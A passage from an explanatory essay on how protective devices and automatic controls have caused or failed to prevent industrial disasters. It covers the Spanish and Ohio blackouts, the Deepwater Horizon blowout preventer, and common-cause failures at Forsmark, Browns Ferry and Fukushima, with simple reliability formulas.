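The load-shedding equipment in both countries worked as designed. Its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, in which the frequency falls and disconnecting customers reduces demand to match the remaining supply. In April 2025 the frequency fell because so many plants had tripped, but they had tripped because of high voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further, because the lines carry less current and the customers' equipment stops absorbing reactive power.

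A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that the grid is short by $D$ megawatts, that the equipment sheds $x$ megawatts of demand, and that each megawatt shed raises the voltage enough to trip $g$ megawatts of generation. The remaining shortage is

$$D - x + gx = D - (1-g)\,x$$

In an ordinary shortage, $g$ is close to zero and shedding works. If $g$ is 0.5, the operator has to disconnect twice as many customers, and if $g$ is above 1, every disconnection makes the shortage worse. The size of $g$ in Spain is unclear. The Spanish government's investigators thought load shedding might have added to the problem. Some of the disconnected districts had rooftop solar panels, so shedding them removed generation as well as demand.

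More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, and many commentators blamed Spain's solar power for the lack of it. UKERC quotes the ENTSO-E panel's finding that Spain would have fallen out of step with the European grid even with much more inertia. Solar and wind plants did contribute, because a rule made them hold a fixed power factor. But the people who wrote the rule chose that, and the same plants can control voltage if required to.

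### Did the relays really cause the cascade?

The voltage might have kept rising anyway, with the relays disconnecting only plants that were already in trouble. Albustami and Taha tested this in simulations of three standard test grids, starting each with the event predicted to cause the largest cascade.

| Change to the simulated grid | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: other plants that trip | 11 | 4 | 17 |
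| No overvoltage relays: plants that reach the trip level | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Relays wait 0.2 seconds: plants that trip | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Plants control voltage: plants that trip | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Without the relays, the voltage became too high at only 5 plants in total, compared with 32 trips with them. So 27 of the 32 trips happened only because earlier trips had pushed the voltage up. A longer delay helped a lot in one grid and hardly at all in the others, whereas voltage control helped in all three. These grids are not Spain's, and nobody has compared the simulations with field measurements. But a separate model by the same two researchers, with plants like those near Granada and Badajoz, collapsed in much the same order as the real grid.

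The evidence from Spain has gaps. In October 2025 the panel still did not know what had caused most of the trips at 12:33:17 and 12:33:18, as Modern Power Systems reported. The final report left some unexplained because, according to pv magazine, companies said they had no fault records. The panel is still probably right about the mechanism, since the voltage rose after each group of trips and the known causes fit it.

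Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that the circumstances went far beyond the N-1 criterion. That is true by the number of plants that tripped, but the criterion concerns unrelated failures, and these trips were related. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, noted that Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before the blackout and that generators had often tripped as a result. Albustami and Taha seem right to conclude that the exact sequence would have been hard to predict but that the weakness was visible in advance.

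Even the official scale for grid incidents was poorly suited to so fast a failure. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, so it did not count as a violation, even though high voltage caused the blackout. A Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), reproduces this part of the panel's report.

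### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 developed over about two hours, and voltages were too low for most of that time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated that the blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand in an area with 50 million people, in Ontario and parts of eight US states. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The blackout cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion.

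At 14:14 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working. The supplier, GE, later found a race condition, a bug in which two parts of a program try to change the same data at once and the result depends on which gets there first. The alarm program got stuck, but nothing on the operators' screens showed this. The lack of alarms looked like normal operation, so they carried on as usual. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a server at 15:08 but did not learn that the alarms were down until an operator told them at 15:42.

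By then three 345 kV lines had tripped, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, after touching trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so overload did not cause the trips. A neighboring utility phoned to say one of the lines had briefly tripped, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report, which did not match the information in the control room.

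Little of this is superstupidity in the strict sense. An alarm only informs people, and the relays on the three lines tripped correctly because the trees had caused real short circuits. But the relay on the Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57 under a very heavy load, with no short circuit on or near the line.

The relay was of a type called zone 3, which watches for faults beyond the end of its own line in case the equipment there fails to clear them. It divides the voltage by the current:

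$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

In a short circuit the current surges and the voltage drops, so $Z$ becomes small and the relay trips. But a severe overload also lowers $Z$. If the voltage falls by a tenth and the current doubles, $Z$ falls to 45% of its former value. On the Sammis-Star line, $Z$ fell low enough to look like a distant fault.

Losing Sammis-Star shifted its load to other lines, and within five minutes relays of this type, or with similar settings, had tripped thirteen other important lines. The task force found that all the relays had worked according to their settings. It estimated that without these trips, the overloaded lines would probably have stayed in service, perhaps for 20 to 30 minutes each, until they sagged into something. One smaller line did last 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal load. The task force thought the delay might have given operators time to notice the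 problem and disconnect some customers in Ohio. It concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread.

NERC, the body that set reliability standards for the North American grid, blamed people and organizations. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), it wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". This is the management objection again, and it explains well how the blackout began. But NERC was writing about causes before the loss of Sammis-Star. Bad tree trimming in Ohio does not explain why the blackout reached New York, which was at least partly due to the relay settings.

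In 2003, northeastern Ohio had no equipment to shed load by automatically disconnecting customers when the voltage fell. The task force's modeling indicated that such equipment might have stopped the cascade before it left the region. Spain had protection of the same basic kind, but it could not stop the blackout there.

### Chile and Curaçao, 2025

Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 began when protection equipment disconnected a 500 kV line that had no fault. The line carried power from the north of the country toward Santiago. Losing it split the grid into parts that could not balance supply and demand, and nearly the whole population lost power. Chile is long and narrow, with few alternative routes for power, so a single wrong disconnection mattered far more than it would have in Ohio. Most customers had power back by the next morning.

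On a small island such as Curaçao, which had a blackout in August 2025, one generator can supply a large share of the demand. If that generator trips, there is no neighboring grid to make up the difference, so load shedding has to be fast and large.

### How large blackouts get

If blackouts grew only by bad luck, with one independent failure after another, very large ones would be almost impossible. Records show that they are merely rare. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) summarizes North American data in which the sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a large event falls slowly as the size increases. Researchers usually describe the tail with a power law,

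$$P(S > x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the number of customers affected and $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants.

If $\alpha = 1.3$, for example, a blackout of more than a million customers is about 20 times rarer than one of more than 100,000, and one of more than 10 million is 20 times rarer again. With a thin-tailed exponential distribution, a first step of a factor of 20 would imply a second step of a factor of about ten trillion. The heavy tail also means that large events account for much of the total harm. Each tenfold increase in size makes a blackout 20 times rarer but 10 times worse, so each size class adds about half as much harm as the one below it. A country can therefore go decades without a major blackout and learn little about its risk.

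Why the tail is heavy is disputed. Benjamin Carreras and colleagues proposed that grids drift toward a critical state. Demand grows and companies use up the spare capacity until there is a blackout, after which they add more, so the grid is always fairly close to the edge. A simple model shows why the edge matters. If each trip causes $\lambda$ further trips on average, a cascade has an average total of

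$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

trips, which is 2 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 but 100 when $\lambda$ is 0.99. At $\lambda = 1$ the sizes follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the average is infinite.

*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead attributes the wide variation in blackout sizes mainly to the variation in city sizes. The American data have a finite average, which means that $\alpha$ is above 1, and its value for blackouts is very close to its value for city populations. This explanation fits the data better than the simplest critical model does, but it cannot explain why failures spread at all. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) found that in simulations the shape of the tail also depended on how much spare capacity the lines had. In the same simulations, removing overloaded lines one at a time instead of all at once made large blackouts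 considerably smaller and less likely, which supports the task force's view that slower trips would have helped in 2003.

Blackouts have a maximum size, because a cascade of trips could in principle take down a whole connected grid but cannot cross to a grid with no electrical connection. The largest blackout so far, in India in July 2012, covered an area with more than 600 million people. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) simulated the grid of the western United States and found that large cascades stopped once the network had broken into small islands. Real cascades have also stopped at electrical borders. The 2003 blackout affected about a tenth of the demand on the eastern North American grid and none on the western or Texan grids, and the rest of Europe was hardly affected when Spain and Portugal lost power.

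Each large blackout in the simulations of the western grid also followed a quiet period, when only a few lines had failed in one area and customers had lost almost no power. Ohio had a similar hour before the 2003 blackout. Spain's grid had two short oscillations in the half hour before it collapsed, but the voltage rise that led to the collapse began only a minute before the first large trip.

### Are the trips worth it?

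Protection engineers have good reasons for much of this. A relay that trips too early causes a blackout lasting hours, but one that trips too late may let a transformer burn out. Replacing a large transformer can take years because manufacturers build them to order. A grid that lost many of them at once might be down for months, with far worse effects than any of the blackouts described here. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day largely because their equipment was intact.

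This argument justifies having protective relays, but it is a weaker defense of their particular settings. The zone 3 relays in Ohio and Michigan tripped lines that could have carried the overload for some time, and many utilities had already stopped using such relays on their largest lines. In Spain, some plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to tolerate. The argument also doesn't count against voltage control, which prevented most of the trips in Albustami and Taha's simulations while leaving the relays in place.

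A grid can be slow to restart even when its equipment is intact. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that do not and build up small islands of supply around them. Power Magazine reports that several of these attempts failed in Spain, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and that operators had to re-energize those areas from neighboring ones. Connections from France and Morocco helped. If France had lost power too, Spain would probably have waited much longer. Voice communications also failed at some companies. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process.

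A cautious solar plant owner will also set the relay to trip early because the owner bears the full cost of a damaged inverter but only a tiny part of the cost of a national blackout. Penalties could change that incentive. Spain's regulator expects to close about fifty cases by March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica, which they say ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). In early December 2026 the regulator had calculated its first fines but might reduce some of the charges from serious to minor, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Small fines would leave most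 owners with the same reason to set their relays to trip early.

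## Emergency devices that do not work when called on: deepwater wells

Some protective devices do nothing when people need them, which engineers call failure on demand. The usual cause is a latent (hidden) fault, such as the missing padlock at Buncefield. A much larger case began on 20 April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig's emergency device on the seabed had four computers, any one of which should have been able to close the well, but the well stayed open for 87 days.

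### How a well stays closed

Oil and gas in deep rock are under high pressure, and a well gives them a way up. During drilling, the crew keeps the well full of mud, a heavy fluid that holds them back by its weight. A column of fluid with density $\rho$ and height $h$ adds a pressure of

$$p = \rho g h$$

at its base, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the pressure at the bottom of the well drops below the pressure in the rock, oil and gas flow in. Drillers call this a kick, and a kick that they cannot control is a blowout.

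Cement does the job once the mud is gone. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had finished drilling and was closing the well until BP could return to produce oil from it. The mud was about 1.7 times as dense as fresh water, and the plan was to replace roughly the top 2,500 meters of it with seawater. That lowers the pressure at the bottom by

$$(\rho_{mud} - \rho_{sea})\,g h \approx (1700 - 1030) \times 9.8 \times 2500 \approx 16 \text{ million pascals}$$

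or about 160 times atmospheric pressure. After that, the well would stay closed only if the cement at the bottom was sound.

The last barrier is the blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves on the seabed through which the drill pipe passes. Its annular preventers are rubber rings that squeeze shut around the pipe. Its pipe rams are steel blocks with rubber seals that do the same thing faster and hold more pressure. Neither closes off the inside of the pipe. The blind shear ram, which the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares to a massive pair of metal scissors, does this by cutting the pipe with two blades and then sealing the entire hole.

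### The pods and the deadman

The most detailed account of the preventer's failure is *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. The crew normally worked the preventer with buttons on the rig, which sent signals down cables to two control pods, one yellow and one blue. Either pod could run the whole preventer alone. Each pod contained two computers, A and B, which controlled solenoid valves. When current flows through a coil in a solenoid valve, it lifts a plunger and lets through the hydraulic fluid that moves the ram. Each valve had one coil for each computer, and one coil was enough to open it.

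An explosion could cut the cables, so the preventer also had an automatic function, usually called the deadman. Once the crew had armed it, it fired if the pods lost power and communication from the rig, contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig, all at the same time. Each computer then ran on its own 9-volt battery. The two computers in a pod shared a 27-volt battery that powered the valves, and pressurized bottles on the seabed supplied the fluid.

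A fail-safe device goes into the state judged least dangerous when it loses power or signal. This design was only partly fail-safe. Losing power and signal triggered the deadman, but the valves needed current to open, so a flat battery could leave the well unsealed. The designers could in principle have used power to hold the ram open, so that it closed whenever the power failed, but then any serious electrical fault would have cut the pipe.

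### The night of 20 April

BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, tested the cement that evening and wrongly concluded that it had sealed the well. At 8:00 the crew resumed replacing mud with seawater. The CSB's simulation indicates that oil and gas began to enter the well at about 8:51, but nobody tried to close it for about another 50 minutes. At about 9:43 the crew closed an annular preventer, which leaked, probably because the flow wore away its rubber. At about 9:47 they closed at least one pipe ram, which stopped the flow from below. By then a lot of gas was above the preventer, and it kept rising to the rig. The first explosions came at about 9:49.

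A few minutes later a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and freed the rig from the well, but nothing happened. The explosions had probably destroyed the cables, and their loss should have triggered the deadman.

Eleven people died and 115 escaped. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) counts 16 injured, and the CSB counts 17. The rig sank two days later, and the spill became the largest in US history.

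Nobody metered the flow, and BP's fine depended on the number of barrels, so the government and BP disputed the size of the spill in court. Government scientists had estimated in 2010 that 4.9 million barrels came out of the well. At trial the government argued that 4.19 million had reached the sea and BP argued for 2.45 million, both after subtracting 810,000 that ships had collected. In January 2015 the judge found that 3.19 million barrels, or about 500 million liters, had reached the sea.

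### Two faults that may have cancelled out

Examiners tested the pods in several rounds over the next 14 months and found broken, missing or misplaced wires in the blue pod. The CSB believes that these faults made the pod register a loss of power and communication from the rig when neither had been lost. The pod then ran on its 27-volt battery, monitoring for a fall in hydraulic pressure, until the battery went flat some time before the accident. Nothing on the rig showed the battery's charge.

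The yellow pod had a different fault. The valve that closed the blind shear ram at high pressure had two coils, and one was wired backwards. When current flowed through both, their magnetic fields opposed each other and the plunger did not move.

| Coils with current | Valve wired correctly | Valve as examiners found it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Opens | Stays shut |
| One | Opens | Opens |
| Neither | Stays shut | Stays shut |

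The deadman always powered both coils, so the yellow pod should have failed too. But when examiners triggered its deadman three times, the ram closed every time, with a delay only in the first test. According to the CSB, computer B's 9-volt battery was nearly exhausted. In the first test, the coils opposed each other until that battery died, and then coil A opened the valve alone. In the later tests the battery was already dead, so there was no delay. Batteries deliver less power in the cold, and the pod was colder on the seabed than in the tests, so the battery had probably failed by 20 April. When the CSB wired a similar valve the same way and cut the power to one coil, the valve opened.

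If this is right, the ram closed only because the yellow pod had two faults. A technician who put in a fresh battery without checking the wiring would have disabled the last working pod.

### Why the ram did not seal the well

The drill pipe had bent and was pressed against one side of the preventer. Part of it lay beyond the ends of the blades, so the ram crushed that part instead of cutting it and could not close fully.

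The CSB thinks the pipe bent because of a difference in pressure. No pipe is perfectly straight, and along a slight curve the outer wall is longer than the inner one. High pressure inside therefore pushes harder toward the outside of the curve and bends the pipe further. Engineers add this to the ordinary force squeezing the pipe from its ends, $F$, to get an effective compression:

$$F_{eff} = F + p_i A_i - p_o A_o$$

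Here $p_i$ and $p_o$ are the pressures inside and outside the pipe, and $A_i$ and $A_o$ are the areas of the circles that its inner and outer walls enclose. For the size of pipe in use that night, each extra 1,000 pounds per square inch of internal pressure adds about eight tonnes, and the pipe can buckle even if $F$ is zero.

When the crew closed the pipe ram, the pressure inside the drill pipe rose above 5,000 pounds per square inch. Outside the pipe, above the ram, the pressure was falling as mud and gas escaped onto the rig. Closing the ram was the only action that stopped the flow, but the pressure difference probably bent the pipe. According to the CSB, the ram then punctured the pipe and started the flow again. This probably did not change the outcome much, because the top of the pipe was on a burning rig that was about to sink.

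### What the other inquiries concluded

BP's investigation, which Bud's Offshore Energy (2010) summarized, concluded that the faults in the two pods very likely stopped the deadman from firing. Transocean thought that the deadman fired on the first night and that the blue battery ran down afterwards. DNV, which examined the preventer for the government, found that off-center pipe had kept the ram from closing, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Government releases DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP*. The CSB agrees with DNV about the pipe, but says that earlier inquiries assumed it had bent days after the blowout began. The ram could also have closed on 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered a separate emergency function.

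The CSB had better evidence than most of the others. A second round of tests had shown that some of the examiners' equipment powered both coils when they thought it was powering one, and only one when they thought it was powering both. But nobody measured the 9-volt battery on the night of the accident, and the CSB says only that its account is the most likely one.

BP and the CSB differ on how much the latent faults mattered. According to BP, bad wiring and a flat battery kept the ram open for two days during which it might have sealed the well. According to the CSB, the electrical faults did not affect the outcome. The ram closed, but it failed to seal the well because its designers had assumed that the pipe would be in the middle. This is the same kind of flawed requirement that caused the MCAS crashes.

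The blind shear ram also could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe that the crew used for most of the drilling at Macondo. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe first with the casing shear ram, which is stronger but does not seal, and then close the blind shear ram. The deadman's program did not include the first cut, so it might have failed on most days of the job even with perfect wiring and full batteries. On 20 April, however, the pipe in the preventer was the thinner, 5½-inch kind.

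### The chance of failure on demand

Suppose that an idle device develops faults at a constant rate $\lambda$, and that a test every $\tau$ hours finds and repairs any fault. At a time $t$ after the last test, the chance that the device is already broken is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that number is small. The device is most reliable just after a test and least reliable just before the next. If the emergency is equally likely at any time, the average chance of failure on demand is

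$$P \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda \tau}{2}$$

Suppose a device fails on average once per 100,000 hours, or a little over eleven years. If it is tested yearly, the chance that it will not work in an emergency is $8{,}760 \times 10^{-5} / 2$, or about 4.4% (one emergency in 23). Monthly testing reduces the chance to about 0.4%.

Norwegian guidelines require the basic sealing functions of a blowout preventer to have less than a 1 in 100 chance of failing. At the same failure rate, this means testing them at least every 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. The guidelines set no such target for cutting pipe, partly because a realistic test can damage the blades.

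The formula assumes that the test can find every fault. If it can find only a fraction $c$ of them, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after $T$ hours, then

$$P \approx c\,\frac{\lambda\tau}{2} + (1-c)\,\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With monthly tests that miss one fault in ten and an overhaul every ten years, the chance of failure is about 4.7%, slightly higher than with a perfect test once a year. Almost all of that risk comes from the faults that the monthly tests miss.

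The manufacturer of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, Cameron, called for inspection and recertification every three to five years, but the Coast Guard found that Transocean had not had it recertified for more than ten. The crew tested the blind shear ram every week, but they closed it at low pressure, which used a different solenoid valve from the deadman's high-pressure one. Neither US rules nor industry guidance required anyone to test the high-pressure valve or the deadman itself.

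The formula also does not cover a part that someone has assembled wrongly, because such a part is broken from the start and has no failure rate. Transocean had probably rebuilt the yellow pod's valve on the rig. Since 2002, the company's instructions had included powering both coils together, which would have revealed the mistake at once, but the CSB found no record that anyone did this.

A test of the whole deadman can also miss a broken pod. If the ram closes, the crew learns only that at least one of the four computers works, so one pod can be broken for years while the system passes every test. If each pod has a 4.4% chance of failing and the pods fail independently, both fail about 0.2% of the time, but once one pod is broken, the system's chance of failing is 4.4%. (Nuclear engineers have studied what happens when one cause disables both a device and its backup.) Cameron's factory test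 avoids the problem by running each computer separately, and the CSB concluded that neither pod could have passed it.

### Alarms that people switched off

Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that managors had "inhibited" the general alarm because they did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning, according to Claims Journal (2010). An inhibited gas detector still showed its warning on the bridge but no longer set off the general alarm, according to gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*. Several gas warnings reached the bridge on the night of the blowout. The crew's procedures called for someone to sound the general alarm by hand once two detectors had gone off, but the Coast Guard found that nobody did.

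The gas detectors also did not shut down the engines automatically. The designers left that to the bridge crew, who had no training or procedure for it. The second explosion was in or near an engine room, and the Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed it. Another safety system, which cut the electrical power if the ventilation safeguards failed, was bypassed. The chief electrician had heard that it had been that way for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass".

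The crew knew about these faults, so the faults were not latent. Crew members had a daily reason to keep the protection from acting, since a false alarm would wake everyone and a real one might never come. Staff at Taum Sauk also had a daily reason to keep the cut-off probes from acting.

### Was this a control-system accident?

The Macondo blowout began with human decisions, although Achenbach gave deepwater wells as an example of superstupidity. People chose the cement, misread the test and removed the mud. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill attributed the loss of the rig to missteps and "an overall failure of management". The offshore regulator's panel put most of the blame on BP, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011). The objection that management was to blame is stronger here than in the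 Boeing case, because even a perfect deadman would not have prevented this blowout.

A working deadman would probably not have saved the eleven people who died either. It fires only after the rig's lines to the preventer are cut, and here that happened after the explosion. An automatic engine shutdown might have saved some of them, but the first explosion was on the drill floor, where most of them were working.

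A blind shear ram that cut the pipe and sealed the well would probably have prevented most of the spill, because the pipe ram had already stopped the flow when the deadman should have fired. The strict definition of superstupidity therefore fits most of the 87 days of pollution but very little of the explosion. Even for the spill, the case is weaker if the CSB is right, because then the controls worked but the blades were unable to seal the well.

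### The rules since 2010

In 2010 US rules did not require a rig like the Deepwater Horizon to have a deadman at all. An interim rule that October made one compulsory. The final version, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012), required crews to test the backup systems and independent experts to verify that the blind shear ram could cut the pipe. (BSEE, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, is the offshore safety regulator.)

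The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* traces the changes since then. A broad 2016 rule set new requirements for preventers and real-time well monitoring. BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers by the time the first Trump administration loosened the rule in 2019. The Biden administration revised it again in 2023. In February 2026 BSEE proposed giving companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a preventer failure, and no longer requiring them to submit their independent experts' qualifications unless BSEE asks. In June it adopted newer industry standards, including a 2018 edition of the preventer standard, according to NIST's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026).

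The equipment rules in force in August 2026 address most of what went wrong with the preventer. According to eCFR's *What are the requirements for a subsea BOP system?*, a subsea preventer must have two shear rams, which the deadman closes in sequence, and a way to move the whole pipe between the blades. The crew must also be able to check the charge in the pods' batteries from the rig.

Under eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, crews must operate the shear rams every 14 days, or every 21 if BSEE approves a plan for monitoring the preventer's condition continuously. If the rams fail once per 100,000 hours, the chance that they don't work when needed is about 0.17% with 14-day tests and 0.25% with 21-day tests. Crews must test the deadman on the rig before lowering the preventer, again when the preventer first reaches the seabed, and after certain repairs. On a four-month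 job without repairs, the same failure rate gives the deadman about a 1.5% chance of not working when needed, nearly nine times the chance for rams tested every 14 days.

The regulation's own text still does not require crews to trigger the deadman from each of the four computers separately. The CSB had identified the lack of such separate tests in 2014 as the main gap in testing. A preventer with one failed pod could still pass the deadman test, although the battery check should now reveal a fault like the blue pod's.

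The regulator is also changing. After the spill, the Interior Department separated the officials who enforce safety from those who lease the seabed to oil companies. In July 2026 it finalized a merger of the two bureaus, which Democrats and environmentalists say reverses a key reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August BSEE and BOEM, the leasing bureau, proposed changes to the real-time monitoring of preventers on Arctic wells, as part of an effort to cut "unnecessary burdens" on companies.

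## One cause that defeats several safeguards: nuclear reactors

The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had two control pods so that it would still work if one failed. Nuclear plants often have four copies of an important safety system for the same reason. The copies help only if they don't all fail together. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason, such as a power surge, a flood or a mistake in a program they all run.

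### Cooling after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, and control rods can stop the splitting within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. For a reactor that ran for $T$ seconds at full power $P_0$, a standard approximation of the heat $t$ seconds after shutdown is

$$\frac{P}{P_0} \approx 0.066\left(t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right)$$

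After a year of operation, this gives about 4% of full power ten seconds after shutdown, 1.1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. Unit 1 at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. An hour after shutdown it would still produce about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away some 35 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces the water, the fuel ends up above the surface, overheats and melts. (Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted this way in 1979, after the rods had shut the reactor down correctly.)

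Stopping the reaction is easier than cooling the fuel afterward, because in most designs a loss of power releases the control rods. Cooling usually requires pumps, which need power for days.

Designers protect a reactor's cooling with redundancy, diversity and separation. Redundancy means installing more copies of a component than the job needs. Diversity means using different kinds of equipment for the same job, such as one pump with an electric motor and another that runs on the reactor's own steam. Separation means putting the copies in different rooms, on different cables, so that one fire or flood cannot reach them all. Redundancy alone is weak because one design flaw can disable every identical copy, and one flood can disable every copy in the same basement.

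### The beta factor

An idle device that fails once per 100,000 hours and gets a test every year has about a 4.4% chance of failure on demand, by the formula used for the blowout preventer. Suppose that a plant has two such devices and needs only one. If they fail independently, the chance that both are broken at a time $t$ after the last test is about $(\lambda t)^2$, and the average over the year is

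$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda\tau)^2}{3} \approx 0.26\%$$

This is somewhat more than 4.4% squared (0.19%), because both devices are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

The beta-factor model adds shared causes. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each device's failures come from something that disables both devices at once:

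$$P \approx \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

With $\beta$ at 10%, the first term is 0.21% and the second 0.44%, for a total of about 0.65%. Sharing only a tenth of their failures makes the pair two and a half times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent. A third device would reduce the chance to about 0.017% if all failures were independent, but with the shared failures it reduces the chance only to 0.45%. Adding more devices cannot bring it below 0.44%.

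The value of $\beta$ is hard to estimate for real equipment because shared failures are rare, so regulators pool their records internationally. *Erfarenheter från international CCF data exchangeprojektet ICDE* (2008), from SKI, then the Swedish nuclear regulator, draws on one such collection, which covers equipment such as diesel generators and valves. The model also crudely assumes that a shared cause disables every copy.

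### Forsmark, 2006

On 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside Sweden's Forsmark 1 reactor disabled two of its four emergency power trains. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the short circuit occurred in the 400 kV switchyard when a disconnector opened under full load. The disturbance sent abnormal voltages through the plant's electrical system, the plant disconnected itself from the grid, and the reactor shut down.

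Each train had a diesel generator, a battery and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), and any two trains were enough. In a UPS, a rectifier turns alternating current into direct current to charge the battery, and an inverter turns direct current back into alternating current for essential equipment. In a surge, the rectifier should disconnect first so that the battery can keep feeding the inverter. According to the European Nuclear Society, the inverter disconnected first in two of the four UPS units, which cut the battery off from the equipment. The diesels in those two trains started but did not connect, because their speed sensors also drew power from the inverter, so losing one inverter disabled two different kinds of backup power in each train.

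In a separate mistake, installers had installed the main generator's low-frequency protection with the phases in the wrong order, so it did not disconnect the generator in time for a 70 kV backup line to take over. According to World Nuclear News' *Forsmark under scrutiny*, operators had to start the two missing trains by hand 22 minutes later, and until then the control room lacked many of its readings.

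The two working trains cooled the reactor, and nothing radioactive escaped. The official event report, archived by the Laka Foundation, describes the cooling capability as "more than adequate". It rates the event at level 2 on the seven-level international scale, rather than level 1, because of the common-cause failure. The higher rating seems right, because all four UPS units were of the same type and nothing in the design ensured that the surge would disable only two of them. If it had disabled all four, the reactor would have had no powered cooling until somebody restored it by hand.

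Sweden also shut down three similar reactors that had not failed. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency warned in *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011) that plants elsewhere might have the same weaknesses.

### Browns Ferry, 2006

Less than four weeks later, on 19 August, both recirculation pumps stopped at Browns Ferry 3, a reactor in Alabama. These pumps push water through the core, and a reactor at high power can become unstable without them. The operators therefore shut the reactor down by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the cause in *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007).

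Each pump had its own computerized controller, but both controllers were on the plant's Ethernet network. Every device on such a network has to read all broadcast messages, even those meant for other devices. Too many messages arrived, and both controllers froze. So did a third controller, which ran part of the water purification system. Staff confirmed through tests that the network could carry enough traffic to cause this. They could not determine whether the third controller had flooded the network or had also frozen because of the traffic, though information from its manufacturer suggested the traffic had frozen it. Turning the pump controllers off and on again restored them. The owner disconnected them from the network before restarting the reactor, and added firewalls.

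Browns Ferry is weaker evidence than Forsmark, because the pumps and controllers were not safety equipment and the shutdown worked normally. But the shared cause was harder to spot than a flood. A diagram of the pumps and their controllers would have shown two separate machines, and both could stop without any hardware breaking.

### Fukushima Unit 1, 2011

Fukushima's Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, A and B, which could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam rose from the reactor into pipes inside a tank of water, condensed, and ran back down by gravity. Each condenser had four valves, and all four had to be open for it to work.

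The earthquake of 11 March 2011 shut down the reactor, and at 14:52 both condensers started automatically. The operators stopped them eleven minutes later, because the reactor was cooling faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. After that they used only condenser A, opening and closing valve 3A to control the pressure. Then the tsunami flooded the diesel generators and the electrical panels in the basements, and Unit 1 had no power from about 15:37.

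The condenser pipes had a circuit for detecting breaks. Sensors at a bend compared the pressure on the inner and outer sides, since steam rushing toward a break would greatly increase the difference. Current flowed through the circuit as long as the difference was normal. A large difference switched the current off, and a relay then started the motors that closed the valves. Losing the power supply also stopped the current, which triggered the same command to close the valves.

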